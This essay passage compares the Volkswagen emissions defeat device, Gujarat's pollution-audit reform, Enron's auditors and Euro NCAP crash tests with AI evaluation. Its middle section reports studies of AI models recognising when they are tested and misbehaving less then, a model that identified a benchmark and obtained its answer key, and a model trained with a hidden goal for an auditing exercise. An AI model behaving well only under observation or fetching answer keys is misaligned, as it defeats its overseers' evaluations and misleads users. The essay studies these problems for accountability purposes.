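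The deception also had commercial benefits. Volkswagen's larger diesels cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution stored in a tank. Because the cars used less of it on the road, they could have a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer intervals between services.

In 2012, exhaust parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the parts. Volkswagen changed the software to start cars in road mode and detect tests more reliably. It installed the new version in cars already on the road during maintenance, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

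### Three cars in California

By then European researchers knew that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The European Commission's research centre had measured NOx emissions on some routes at four to seven times the legal limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, decided to test diesels sold in America, where the limits were tighter, because it hoped to show European lawmakers that diesels could pollute less.

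The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University. The team's slides, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), put the award at about $69,387, after the university had proposed a larger project for $193,662. The team had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida but moved to southern California to find suitable cars. There it was able to use CARB's certification laboratory.

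The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW between March and May 2013. It put portable measuring equipment in each car and drove five routes, covering a motorway, three city centres and a mountain road. It also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results, which the table compares with the legal limit for NOx.

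| Car | Official test in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not part of CARB's tests | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on the mountain road |

The comparison was strong because the same two Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory and failed on the road. The team checked the portable equipment used on the Passat against CARB's instruments, which made a measurement error unlikely. It also scanned the cars for faults and found none. The road tests used warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones, so emissions should have been lower than in the laboratory.

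Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating and warned against drawing conclusions about diesels in general from three cars. But the BMW's results suggested that a diesel could meet the limit in most kinds of driving. In a note for the US Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, Yacobucci (2015) inferred that technical feasibility did not explain Volkswagen's choice.

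### From a discrepancy to an admission

The team presented its data in March 2014. CARB and the EPA ran further tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen's employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and in December the company announced a voluntary recall meant to fix the fault. In March 2015 employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, told CARB that the group's larger diesels did not have the problem. CARB approved the 2016 models the next day, but those engines also had a defeat device.

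The regulators then threatened to refuse certificates for Volkswagen's smaller 2016 diesels. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his supervisors and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. The company formally admitted using the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

About 11 million cars worldwide had the engine software, according to Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue*, part of its 2015 annual report. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the U.S. total at about 590,000, including cars with larger engines. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier U.S. settlements worth $15.7 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

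### Why the official checks missed it

The regulators had far more money and authority than the university team, but they kept repeating a test that the software could recognise, and the cars would have passed it however many times it was run. American manufacturers had to test cars again after production, and the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci reports that neither programme found a problem, and concludes that non-standard testing was needed to reveal the software.

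European authorities had even less chance of finding the defeat device, because EU emissions standards then applied only when a car was new and there was no equivalent of the EPA's later checks. Transport & Environment's *See, hear, speak no evil* examined the evidence that four national authorities gave to the European Parliament and found that none had looked beyond the official test. Transport & Environment campaigns for tighter rules, but the European Court of Auditors also lists the lack of checks for defeat devices among the weaknesses that Parliament identified.

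Regulators already had reasons to be suspicious. The EPA had been finding defeat devices since the 1970s, including some in Volkswagens, and European officials had known since at least 2011 that cars emitted more on the road than in laboratory tests. But hills, cold weather and heavy traffic can also cause such a gap, and a manufacturer can always suggest another explanation. The West Virginia results did not establish the cause, but they gave CARB and the EPA reason to keep questioning Volkswagen, which needed their approval to sell its next models.

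### What Europe changed

The EU added a road test. Each new type of car must now carry portable emissions-measuring equipment through urban, rural and motorway driving, and its average emissions must stay below a limit over both the whole trip and the urban part. The first limit for diesels was 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 and higher than the 128 the Commission first proposed. It fell to about 114 for all new cars in 2021, and later rules tightened it further.

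Member states must also check cars already in use, and manufacturers must declare how their software controls emissions. Independent groups can run tests that count towards enforcement, although the cost may limit how many do. The European Commission can test cars itself, review national authorities' work, withdraw approvals and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car.

New diesels have become much cleaner. Diesels built to the two previous EU standards emitted an average of about 800 and 450 milligrams per kilometre on the road. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had passed the road test at 168 milligrams or less. That figure comes from approval tests, but measurements of passing traffic agree with it. *Detected or not?* (Yang, Rushton and Tate, 2025) found that many readings from the latest diesels were too low for roadside sensors to measure reliably. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from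 the diesel emission scandal* (2025) credits the road test with bringing diesels into compliance. It is harder to say how much the threat of fines contributed, because the EU introduced its other reforms at around the same time.

The repairs did less for older cars. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million vehicles, but the European Court of Auditors found that the limited data showed only a small effect on NOx. ICCT (2025) counts 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions, and 11 million with emissions so high that a defeat device is almost certain. It also reports that some diesels certified to the strictest standards emit two to four times the limit. Manufacturers can also design cars for the road test, which does not cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7°C.

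### AI models that recognise tests

AI models can also behave differently in tests, and several studies have measured how well they recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given a random example of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges and 50 per cent for guessing.

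This matters if models behave better when they recognise a test, and there is evidence that some do. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But after the training, the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the model misbehaved less in those cases. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

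Anthropic reported a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated safety check, the model wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

In 2026, Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been weak evidence of how it behaved elsewhere. In March, Anthropic described two runs in which the same model guessed that it was answering a benchmark question, identified the benchmark and obtained the answer key. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries, concluded in February that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and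 that this made testing before release less reliable.

None of this shows that a developer did what Volkswagen did. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to cheat emissions tests and hid it from regulators. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes descriptions of tests and because test scenarios often look artificial. If training rewards good behaviour mainly in such scenarios, the model may learn to behave well there and less well elsewhere. Once the developer knows about this difference, its responsibility changes, because publishing the good result without mentioning the difference would mislead buyers, even if nobody planned the behaviour.

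The American definition of a defeat device covers any part of a car's design that makes the emissions controls less effective in normal driving, with a few exceptions, such as protecting the engine. It does not require proof of what the engineers intended. An AI rule could likewise be based on whether a model's safeguards work less well in ordinary use than in tests.

Measuring that difference would be harder for a model than for a car, because AI safety has no agreed measure comparable to grams of NOx. A model may also behave worse in a test than in use, for example because it treats an obviously fictional scenario as a game. Surprise tests would help less than they do with cars, because a capable model may recognise a test it has never seen, whereas Volkswagen's software looked for patterns that its engineers had specified.

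AI developers have some methods that CARB lacked. They can study a model's internal workings, as Anthropic did, or run a new model on real past conversations. Outside researchers can rarely do either, because the developer holds the model and the conversations.

### Special versions for public rankings

Some developers have also deliberately chosen which model to submit for a test. LMArena runs a popular ranking in which users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that put it second. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released to developers. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

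Meta had called the ranked version experimental, so it had partly disclosed the difference. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Meta's conduct is closer to Volkswagen's than anything a model learns by accident, because people chose to present one product for testing and another to customers. But Meta broke no law comparable to the Clean Air Act.

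A developer can also gain from testing many versions in private and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena's ranking before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the study and said testing before release helped developers find the versions users preferred.

Some of the advantage would exist even if the versions were equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a score with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value. A buyer who sees only that score cannot tell how much of it is luck. The people who run a ranking can prevent this by publishing every result or by testing the chosen version again with new votes.

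### What outside AI researchers need

The West Virginia team could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission. It could get the same cars that customers drove and take them on public roads, and no contract stopped it from measuring the exhaust. CARB lent the team its laboratory and then acted on the results.

AI researchers depend much more on the companies they study than the Volkswagen researchers did. Most models run on the developer's computers, so the developer can see the researchers' prompts, change the model during a study or close the researchers' accounts. Researchers need access to the version that customers use, and notice when it changes. Some studies also require unpublished information, which developers have given to selected evaluators such as METR. Brundage and colleagues report that companies usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms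 the public rarely sees, and that the companies can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Second, researchers need legal protection. Many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety researcher may have to do. Researchers may lose their accounts, and they also worry about American laws on computer hacking and breaking digital locks. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical one, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least give them a fair appeal. More than 350 researchers, journalists and campaigners signed a letter in support.

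Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. Software companies have long run programmes for reporting security holes, but many AI flaws, such as dangerous medical advice or bias against a group, are not security holes in the usual sense. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also led by Longpre, proposed a standard report form, reporting programmes that accept all kinds of flaws, and a central body to pass reports on. A shared channel would help because one flaw often affects models from several companies and the products other firms build on them. At present a researcher may warn one developer and leave the others unaware.

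Companies have good reasons to be cautious about safe harbours for researchers. Their monitoring systems cannot easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal, and a broad promise would give criminals an excuse. A researcher might expose users' private data, or publish a way around a safeguard before the company can repair it. Companies may also receive thousands of trivial reports. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, leaving companies free to block everyone else. Brundage and colleagues support narrow safe harbours that cover only researchers who follow good practice and do not shield anyone from liability for real harm.

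American law only partly protects outside researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not clearly cover research on bias or harmful advice, and it does not stop companies from suing. In October 2024 the Library of Congress refused to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI from the law on digital locks. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles to this research came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

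Companies have adopted some protections voluntarily. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for many firms, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research that its clients can adopt. In March OpenAI opened a programme that rewards reports of safety flaws, although it excluded general ways of getting a model to break its content rules.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed promise to outside evaluators. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing or publishing. In return, the evaluators must not misuse personal data, endanger the public or disrupt the service, and must follow the company's disclosure policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.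 The signatories set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a team that a company rejects may still have to work without these protections.

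## Factory audits in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses its own evaluator can avoid a strict one. The EU code of practice largely leaves this choice to AI developers, and audited companies in most other industries also choose their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They compared factories that hired and paid their own pollution auditors with factories whose auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a common fund. The assigned auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less.

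### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court concluded that government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. It ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired an audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year for about a day each time. They measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

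The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

These safeguards did not work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the required measurements. The board considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to abolish the scheme, complaining that the board ignored the results.

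Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) add in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, their report to the study's funder, that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. Akerlof's model predicts this outcome, with honest audits in place of good cars.

### Four changes at once

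The study covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About nine in ten made textiles. The study randomly assigned 233 factories to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one.

The new system began with three changes. The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor it had to use. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, which the researchers call backchecks, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.

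In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck by the standard deviation of the backchecks, which measures how widely those readings vary. This put all the pollutants on one scale, so the researchers could average the results into a single score for each auditor. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

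Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise backchecks at factories in the old system. The researchers did not pass these results to the board or use them to set anyone's pay, so they could compare honesty under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at both groups of factories, including those that had never submitted an audit.

### More honest reports and cleaner water

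The limit for dust and soot from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of factories above the limit, while the backchecks found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. This bunching alone does not prove fraud, because factories might clean their smoke just enough to comply, but the backchecks of the same pollutant showed no bunching there.

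| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backchecks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29 in 100 readings | About 5 in 100 readings |

The last row compares auditors' reports with backchecks across all the pollutants. In the old system, 56 per cent of backcheck readings met the limits, but auditors reported that about 85 per cent of theirs did. The new system reduced this difference by about 80 per cent.

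Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working in the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because of a drop in water pollution. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was about half as high under the new system, according to Duflo and colleagues' report to the funder. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the overall result. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

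The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

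A parallel experiment tested whether more government inspections would help. Inspectors visited the selected factories about twice as often, and the board issued more than twice as many citations. But it did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties, and in a preliminary analysis, pollution did not clearly fall.

### Which parts of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, so the experiment is strong evidence for the package of changes but not for any single one.

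The timing of accuracy pay offers some evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed at those factories at the same time. The evidence for backchecks is more tentative. At factories in the old system, auditors reported more accurately if a college had recently rechecked their work elsewhere. The data cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the central fund.

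The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks them, they can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. If a factory chooses its auditor, backchecks are a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency still attracts customers. Random assignment is also not enough if the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements.

The new system's estimated cost was about $1,300 per factory, and its estimated benefit was about $7,300. Both figures are rough, and the benefit depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

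### How the reform lasted and spread

The board made the main changes permanent. According to 3ie, the non-profit that funded the study, the board's revised scheme of January 2015 included random assignment of auditors, set fees and rechecks by academic experts. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the board still planned to assign auditors at random for 2020–21.

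Later evidence on audit quality is discouraging. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter from a 2022 report by India's national auditor, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six included a calculation of the factory's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. Some air readings did not match the board's own inspections or the factories' continuous monitors. The board had not published the reports, and the state had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018 while the board's workload grew. The 26 reports covered industries such as power, cement and oil refining as well as textiles, so they are not a direct follow-up of the experiment. But they suggest that randomly assigning auditors does little good if the regulator lacks the staff to read the results.

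Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* describes national rules, issued in August 2025, that extend random assignment of auditors across India. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. The rules do not require anyone to publish the audits. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs pooled fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

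### Enron and the auditor of auditors

Financial auditing is the best-known case of companies paying their own auditors. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits before it collapsed in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited it since the 1980s. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Early in 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, noted that fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

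Andersen had personal as well as financial ties to Enron, whose chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. Large accounting firms reviewed one another's work, but Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review around the time Enron collapsed. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

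Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires them, rather than management. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the lead partner must hand the audit to another partner after five years. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. Gujarat's old system had such a rule, but false reports were still common, probably because the next firm also wanted to please the factory.

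The act also introduced a cooling-off period, which bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. Without this rule, an auditor might go easy on a future employer or find it awkward to challenge a former colleague. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in AI for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. But few people have the skills to audit AI, and many of them have worked for a developer, so a long waiting period would leave auditors short of staff.

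The act's largest change was to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC. It registers and inspects audit firms, sets their standards and can fine or ban them. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so it does not depend on audit firms for money.

The PCAOB found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46 per cent in 2023. For the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. These rates do not describe audits in general, because the PCAOB picks many risky ones, and a poor audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But inspectors still often find serious problems more than 20 years after the reform, even at firms that expect an inspection every year.

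The PCAOB has since lost political support. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan on procedural grounds. The SEC's chairman forced out the head of the PCAOB in July. The SEC later replaced most of the board's members and cut its 2026 budget by about 9 per cent. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Its standards would need government approval, so it would be open to similar political pressure.

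### What people expect from an audit

When a company fails soon after a clean audit, the public often blames the auditor. Sometimes the auditor did poor work, as at Enron. But people also expect more from an audit than it offers, which accountants call the audit expectations gap.

The auditor of a company's accounts offers "reasonable assurance" that they contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it could influence the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not certainty, because auditors test samples and fraudsters forge documents. The auditor does not promise that the company is well run or that it has committed no fraud. American auditors must warn of substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year, but the absence of a warning does not guarantee that it will.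 In a 2019 survey of 11,000 people in 11 countries by the accounting body ACCA, 70 per cent thought that audits should evolve to prevent company failures.

In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors do into three parts. Some expectations are unreasonable, such as the hope that auditors will catch every fraud. Others are reasonable, but the standards do not require auditors to meet them, and some auditors fail to do what the standards already require. The remedies are, in turn, better explanations, stricter standards and discipline for auditors.

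AI audits could easily produce the same gap. An auditor might confirm that a developer followed its own safety policy, and a hospital might take this to mean that the model is safe to use with patients. But the policy could be weak, or might not mention hospitals. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure that states its scope, conclusions, reasoning and level of assurance. This would help careful readers, but many customers will see only the word "audited" in an advertisement.

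### Who could pay AI evaluators

The simplest arrangement, and the one in the White House deal, is for **the developer** to choose and pay the auditor. This leaves in place the conflict of interest that corrupted the old system in Gujarat. AI laws and bills in several American states try to limit it with independence clauses. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard contract terms make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

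An evaluator can refuse developers' money and rely on donations, as METR largely does. But it still needs access to unreleased models, confidential documents and staff, and may soften its criticism because a developer can give that access to a friendlier evaluator next time. Any free computing credits it accepts are also worth money. A legal right of access would reduce its dependence on developers more than refusing fees does. Donors have interests too, and may prefer work on the risks that worry them most.

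Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the evaluators. This option is closest to the new system in Gujarat, where the researchers proposed charging factories to keep the fund going. A common fund breaks the link between a particular report and a particular payment, but developers could still lobby together for a small levy or weak rules. The experiment included 473 factories, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so each company would provide a large share of the money and have more influence over the fund.

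Anthropic's proposal, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, includes government funding as another way to keep evaluators independent of any one developer. This funding frees evaluators from the companies but leaves them dependent on politicians, who can cut the budget of an evaluator that embarrasses them. A government may also want its AI industry to beat foreign rivals, or may use the models in its own armed forces.

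Buyers and investors who rely on an evaluation want it to be accurate, so their interests are closer to the public's. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two agencies that rated the same companies' credit, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. However, few buyers will pay for a published result, because anyone can use it for free. If the evaluator keeps the result private to protect its income, the public learns nothing. Insurers could also pay, but they have little reason to look for harms that their policies exclude.

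In all of these arrangements, who chooses the evaluator matters as well as who pays. A developer that pays into a common fund but picks its own evaluator can still choose a lenient one. Paying the evaluator directly might do little damage if someone else sets the fee and assigns the evaluator.

### When reputation is enough

The case for letting the audited company pay is reasonable. The company can sign a contract within weeks, while a government would need a law, an agency and a way to collect a levy. Funding also grows with the number of audits. An auditor who stays with one client learns how it works, and paying a new auditor to learn this every year would be expensive. Duflo and colleagues accept this last point and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex industries such as finance.

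Supporters also expect reputation to keep auditors honest. An audit is worth buying only if outsiders believe it, so a well-known firm has reason not to risk its name for one client. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups made a related argument about AI auditors in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They argued that professional standards, credentials and legal accountability may matter even more than whether the auditor is a third party.

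Concern for their reputation gives auditors some reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues found signs that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat's old system, and they think reputation works better in markets with a few large audit firms. But Andersen, Enron's auditor, was a large firm in such a market. Enron brought in well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had much more to lose than to gain from a lenient audit. The partners who handled the account had different incentives, because much of their success depended on that client. The damage to its reputation eventually destroyed Andersen, but only after Enron's investors and employees had lost their money. Duflo and colleagues conclude from American experience that even a very concentrated audit market needs a regulator to keep reporting reliable.

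Reputation is likely to be enough to keep auditors honest when no single client matters much to the auditor or its staff, when outsiders soon discover bad audits, and when an overseer can punish them. AI evaluation does not yet meet these conditions. An evaluator whose clients are six frontier developers would lose a sixth of them if one left, and a false assurance about a rare catastrophe might go unnoticed for years.

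Repeat checks would help, and in one respect they should be easier in AI than in Gujarat. A factory's waste water changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same version. This would work for numerical results, but less well for judgements such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate, on which honest experts may disagree.

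Another way to check evaluators is to plant a problem and see whether they report it. In their report to their funder, Duflo and colleagues give a theoretical example in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a till to see whether the cashier declares the surplus. They thought the method impractical in Gujarat, where the board would have had to encourage factories to pollute. AI developers can use it safely in a laboratory. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the goal, and the one that failed had only black-box access. To test outside evaluators this way, a regulator would need the developer to build the altered model and not tell the evaluators about the alteration.

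## Euro NCAP's crash-test stars

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crash-tests new cars and publishes a rating of up to five stars for each. It depends on buyers, journalists and rival manufacturers to notice a bad result, because it can't close a factory as the regulator that Gujarat's auditors reported to could.

Type approval, which Volkswagen's diesels passed, decides whether a manufacturer may sell a car at all. Euro NCAP compares cars that are already legal, and its requirements generally go beyond the law. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, puts a car that only meets the legal requirements at no stars, while What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?* puts it at about one.

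### Who pays and who picks the car

When *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) reviewed Euro NCAP's history, the organisation had 12 members: seven national or regional governments, the International Automobile Federation, two motoring clubs, Consumers International and a research centre for motor insurers. Any member, manufacturer or other organisation can nominate a model, and whoever nominates it pays for the tests. Euro NCAP puts the cost at several hundred thousand euros. A full assessment normally takes six cars, and the crash tests destroy four of them.

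Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) normally lets a manufacturer that sponsors a test choose the laboratory. This resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but the manufacturer controls less of the process. Euro NCAP writes the test methods, can overrule the choice of laboratory, and does not let one laboratory test the same make more than three times in a row.

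Euro NCAP also decides how to obtain its test cars, which must come from normal production, run the latest software and be randomly selected. Ideally they come from a dealer or the production line. According to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*, if a model is not yet on sale, the organisation may visit the factory or draw identification numbers from the manufacturer's list. If prototype parts turn up in a test car, the manufacturer must pay for a new test. The test cars for its next two models must then come from dealers' stock or a factory visit, at least a month after the first customers receive their cars.

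These rules mainly guard against specially prepared cars. A lenient laboratory would be harder to spot, and the clearest safeguard against one is the limit of three tests in a row.

### One car under the 2026 rules

In September 2026 Euro NCAP (2026) published its results for the CUPRA Raval, a small electric car. It rated the car twice, once with standard equipment and once with an optional "Safety Pack" of extra driver-assistance technology. Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car can earn up to 100 points in each of four stages, and each star rating requires a minimum score in every stage.

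| Stage | What earns points | Needed for five stars in 2026 | Standard Raval | Raval with Safety Pack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Monitoring the driver and seat belts; help with speed and steering | 60% | 58% | 72% |
| Crash Avoidance | Automatic braking; staying in lane | 70% | 66% | 77% |
| Crash Protection | Frontal, side and rear impacts; impacts with pedestrians and cyclists | 80% | 91% | 91% |
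| Post-Crash Safety | Information for rescuers; automatic emergency calls; getting people out | 80% | 95% | 95% |

The four-star minimum is 10 points lower in each stage, so the standard Raval got four stars. With the pack it got five.

A strong score can make up for a weak one only to a small extent. In the first three stages, a car can use up to five surplus points to fill a gap in a neighbouring stage. The standard Raval had 11 more points than it needed for five stars in Crash Protection, enough to cover the four it lacked in Crash Avoidance. But it also lacked two in Safe Driving, and it could not reach five stars because Crash Protection is not next to Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance had no surplus.

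The same rule appears to have helped the Nissan Leaf, which got four stars in November results despite scoring 58 per cent for Crash Avoidance, two points below the four-star minimum (Hesse, 2026, *Euro NCAP 2026*). Euro NCAP introduced the rule mainly to stop tiny differences in score from changing a rating. It also argues that technologies in neighbouring stages can address similar crashes. A separate rule limits a car to four stars, whatever its total score, if any part of a crash dummy's body gets the worst grade, red.

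### The Rover 100 and the race for five stars

In the mid-1990s, European law required only one full-scale crash test, a head-on crash into a rigid block, meant only to limit how far the steering column moved into the cabin. Euro NCAP used more realistic frontal and side impacts, which European governments had developed together, and published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997. The highest score was four stars. According to evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three, four other cars got two, and the Rover 100 got one. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that the Rover's dummy missed the airbag and hit its head on the front pillar.

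According to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP*, manufacturers attacked the tests, claiming that a car would have to be built like a battering ram to pass and that four stars were impossible. Five months later the Volvo S40 got four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so.

The Rover 100 went out of production within about a year of its crash-test result. What Car? says this was because the test put buyers off, and evo reports that sales "tanked". But Prince (1998), in *Farewell to the Metro* for *The Independent*, blamed falling sales on the car's age and cramped interior and did not mention the crash test. The Rover 100 was a renamed version of a car launched in 1980. Two of the rivals that Prince says outsold it, the Renault Clio and Nissan Micra, had only two stars. The test probably hurt a car that was already failing, but none of these accounts gives the monthly sales figures that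 would show by how much.

Manufacturers soon began to pay for tests of their own cars. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to get five stars, a rating Euro NCAP had made possible by adding a sideways impact with a pole. Van Ratingen and colleagues report that manufacturers increasingly made five stars the goal for every new model.

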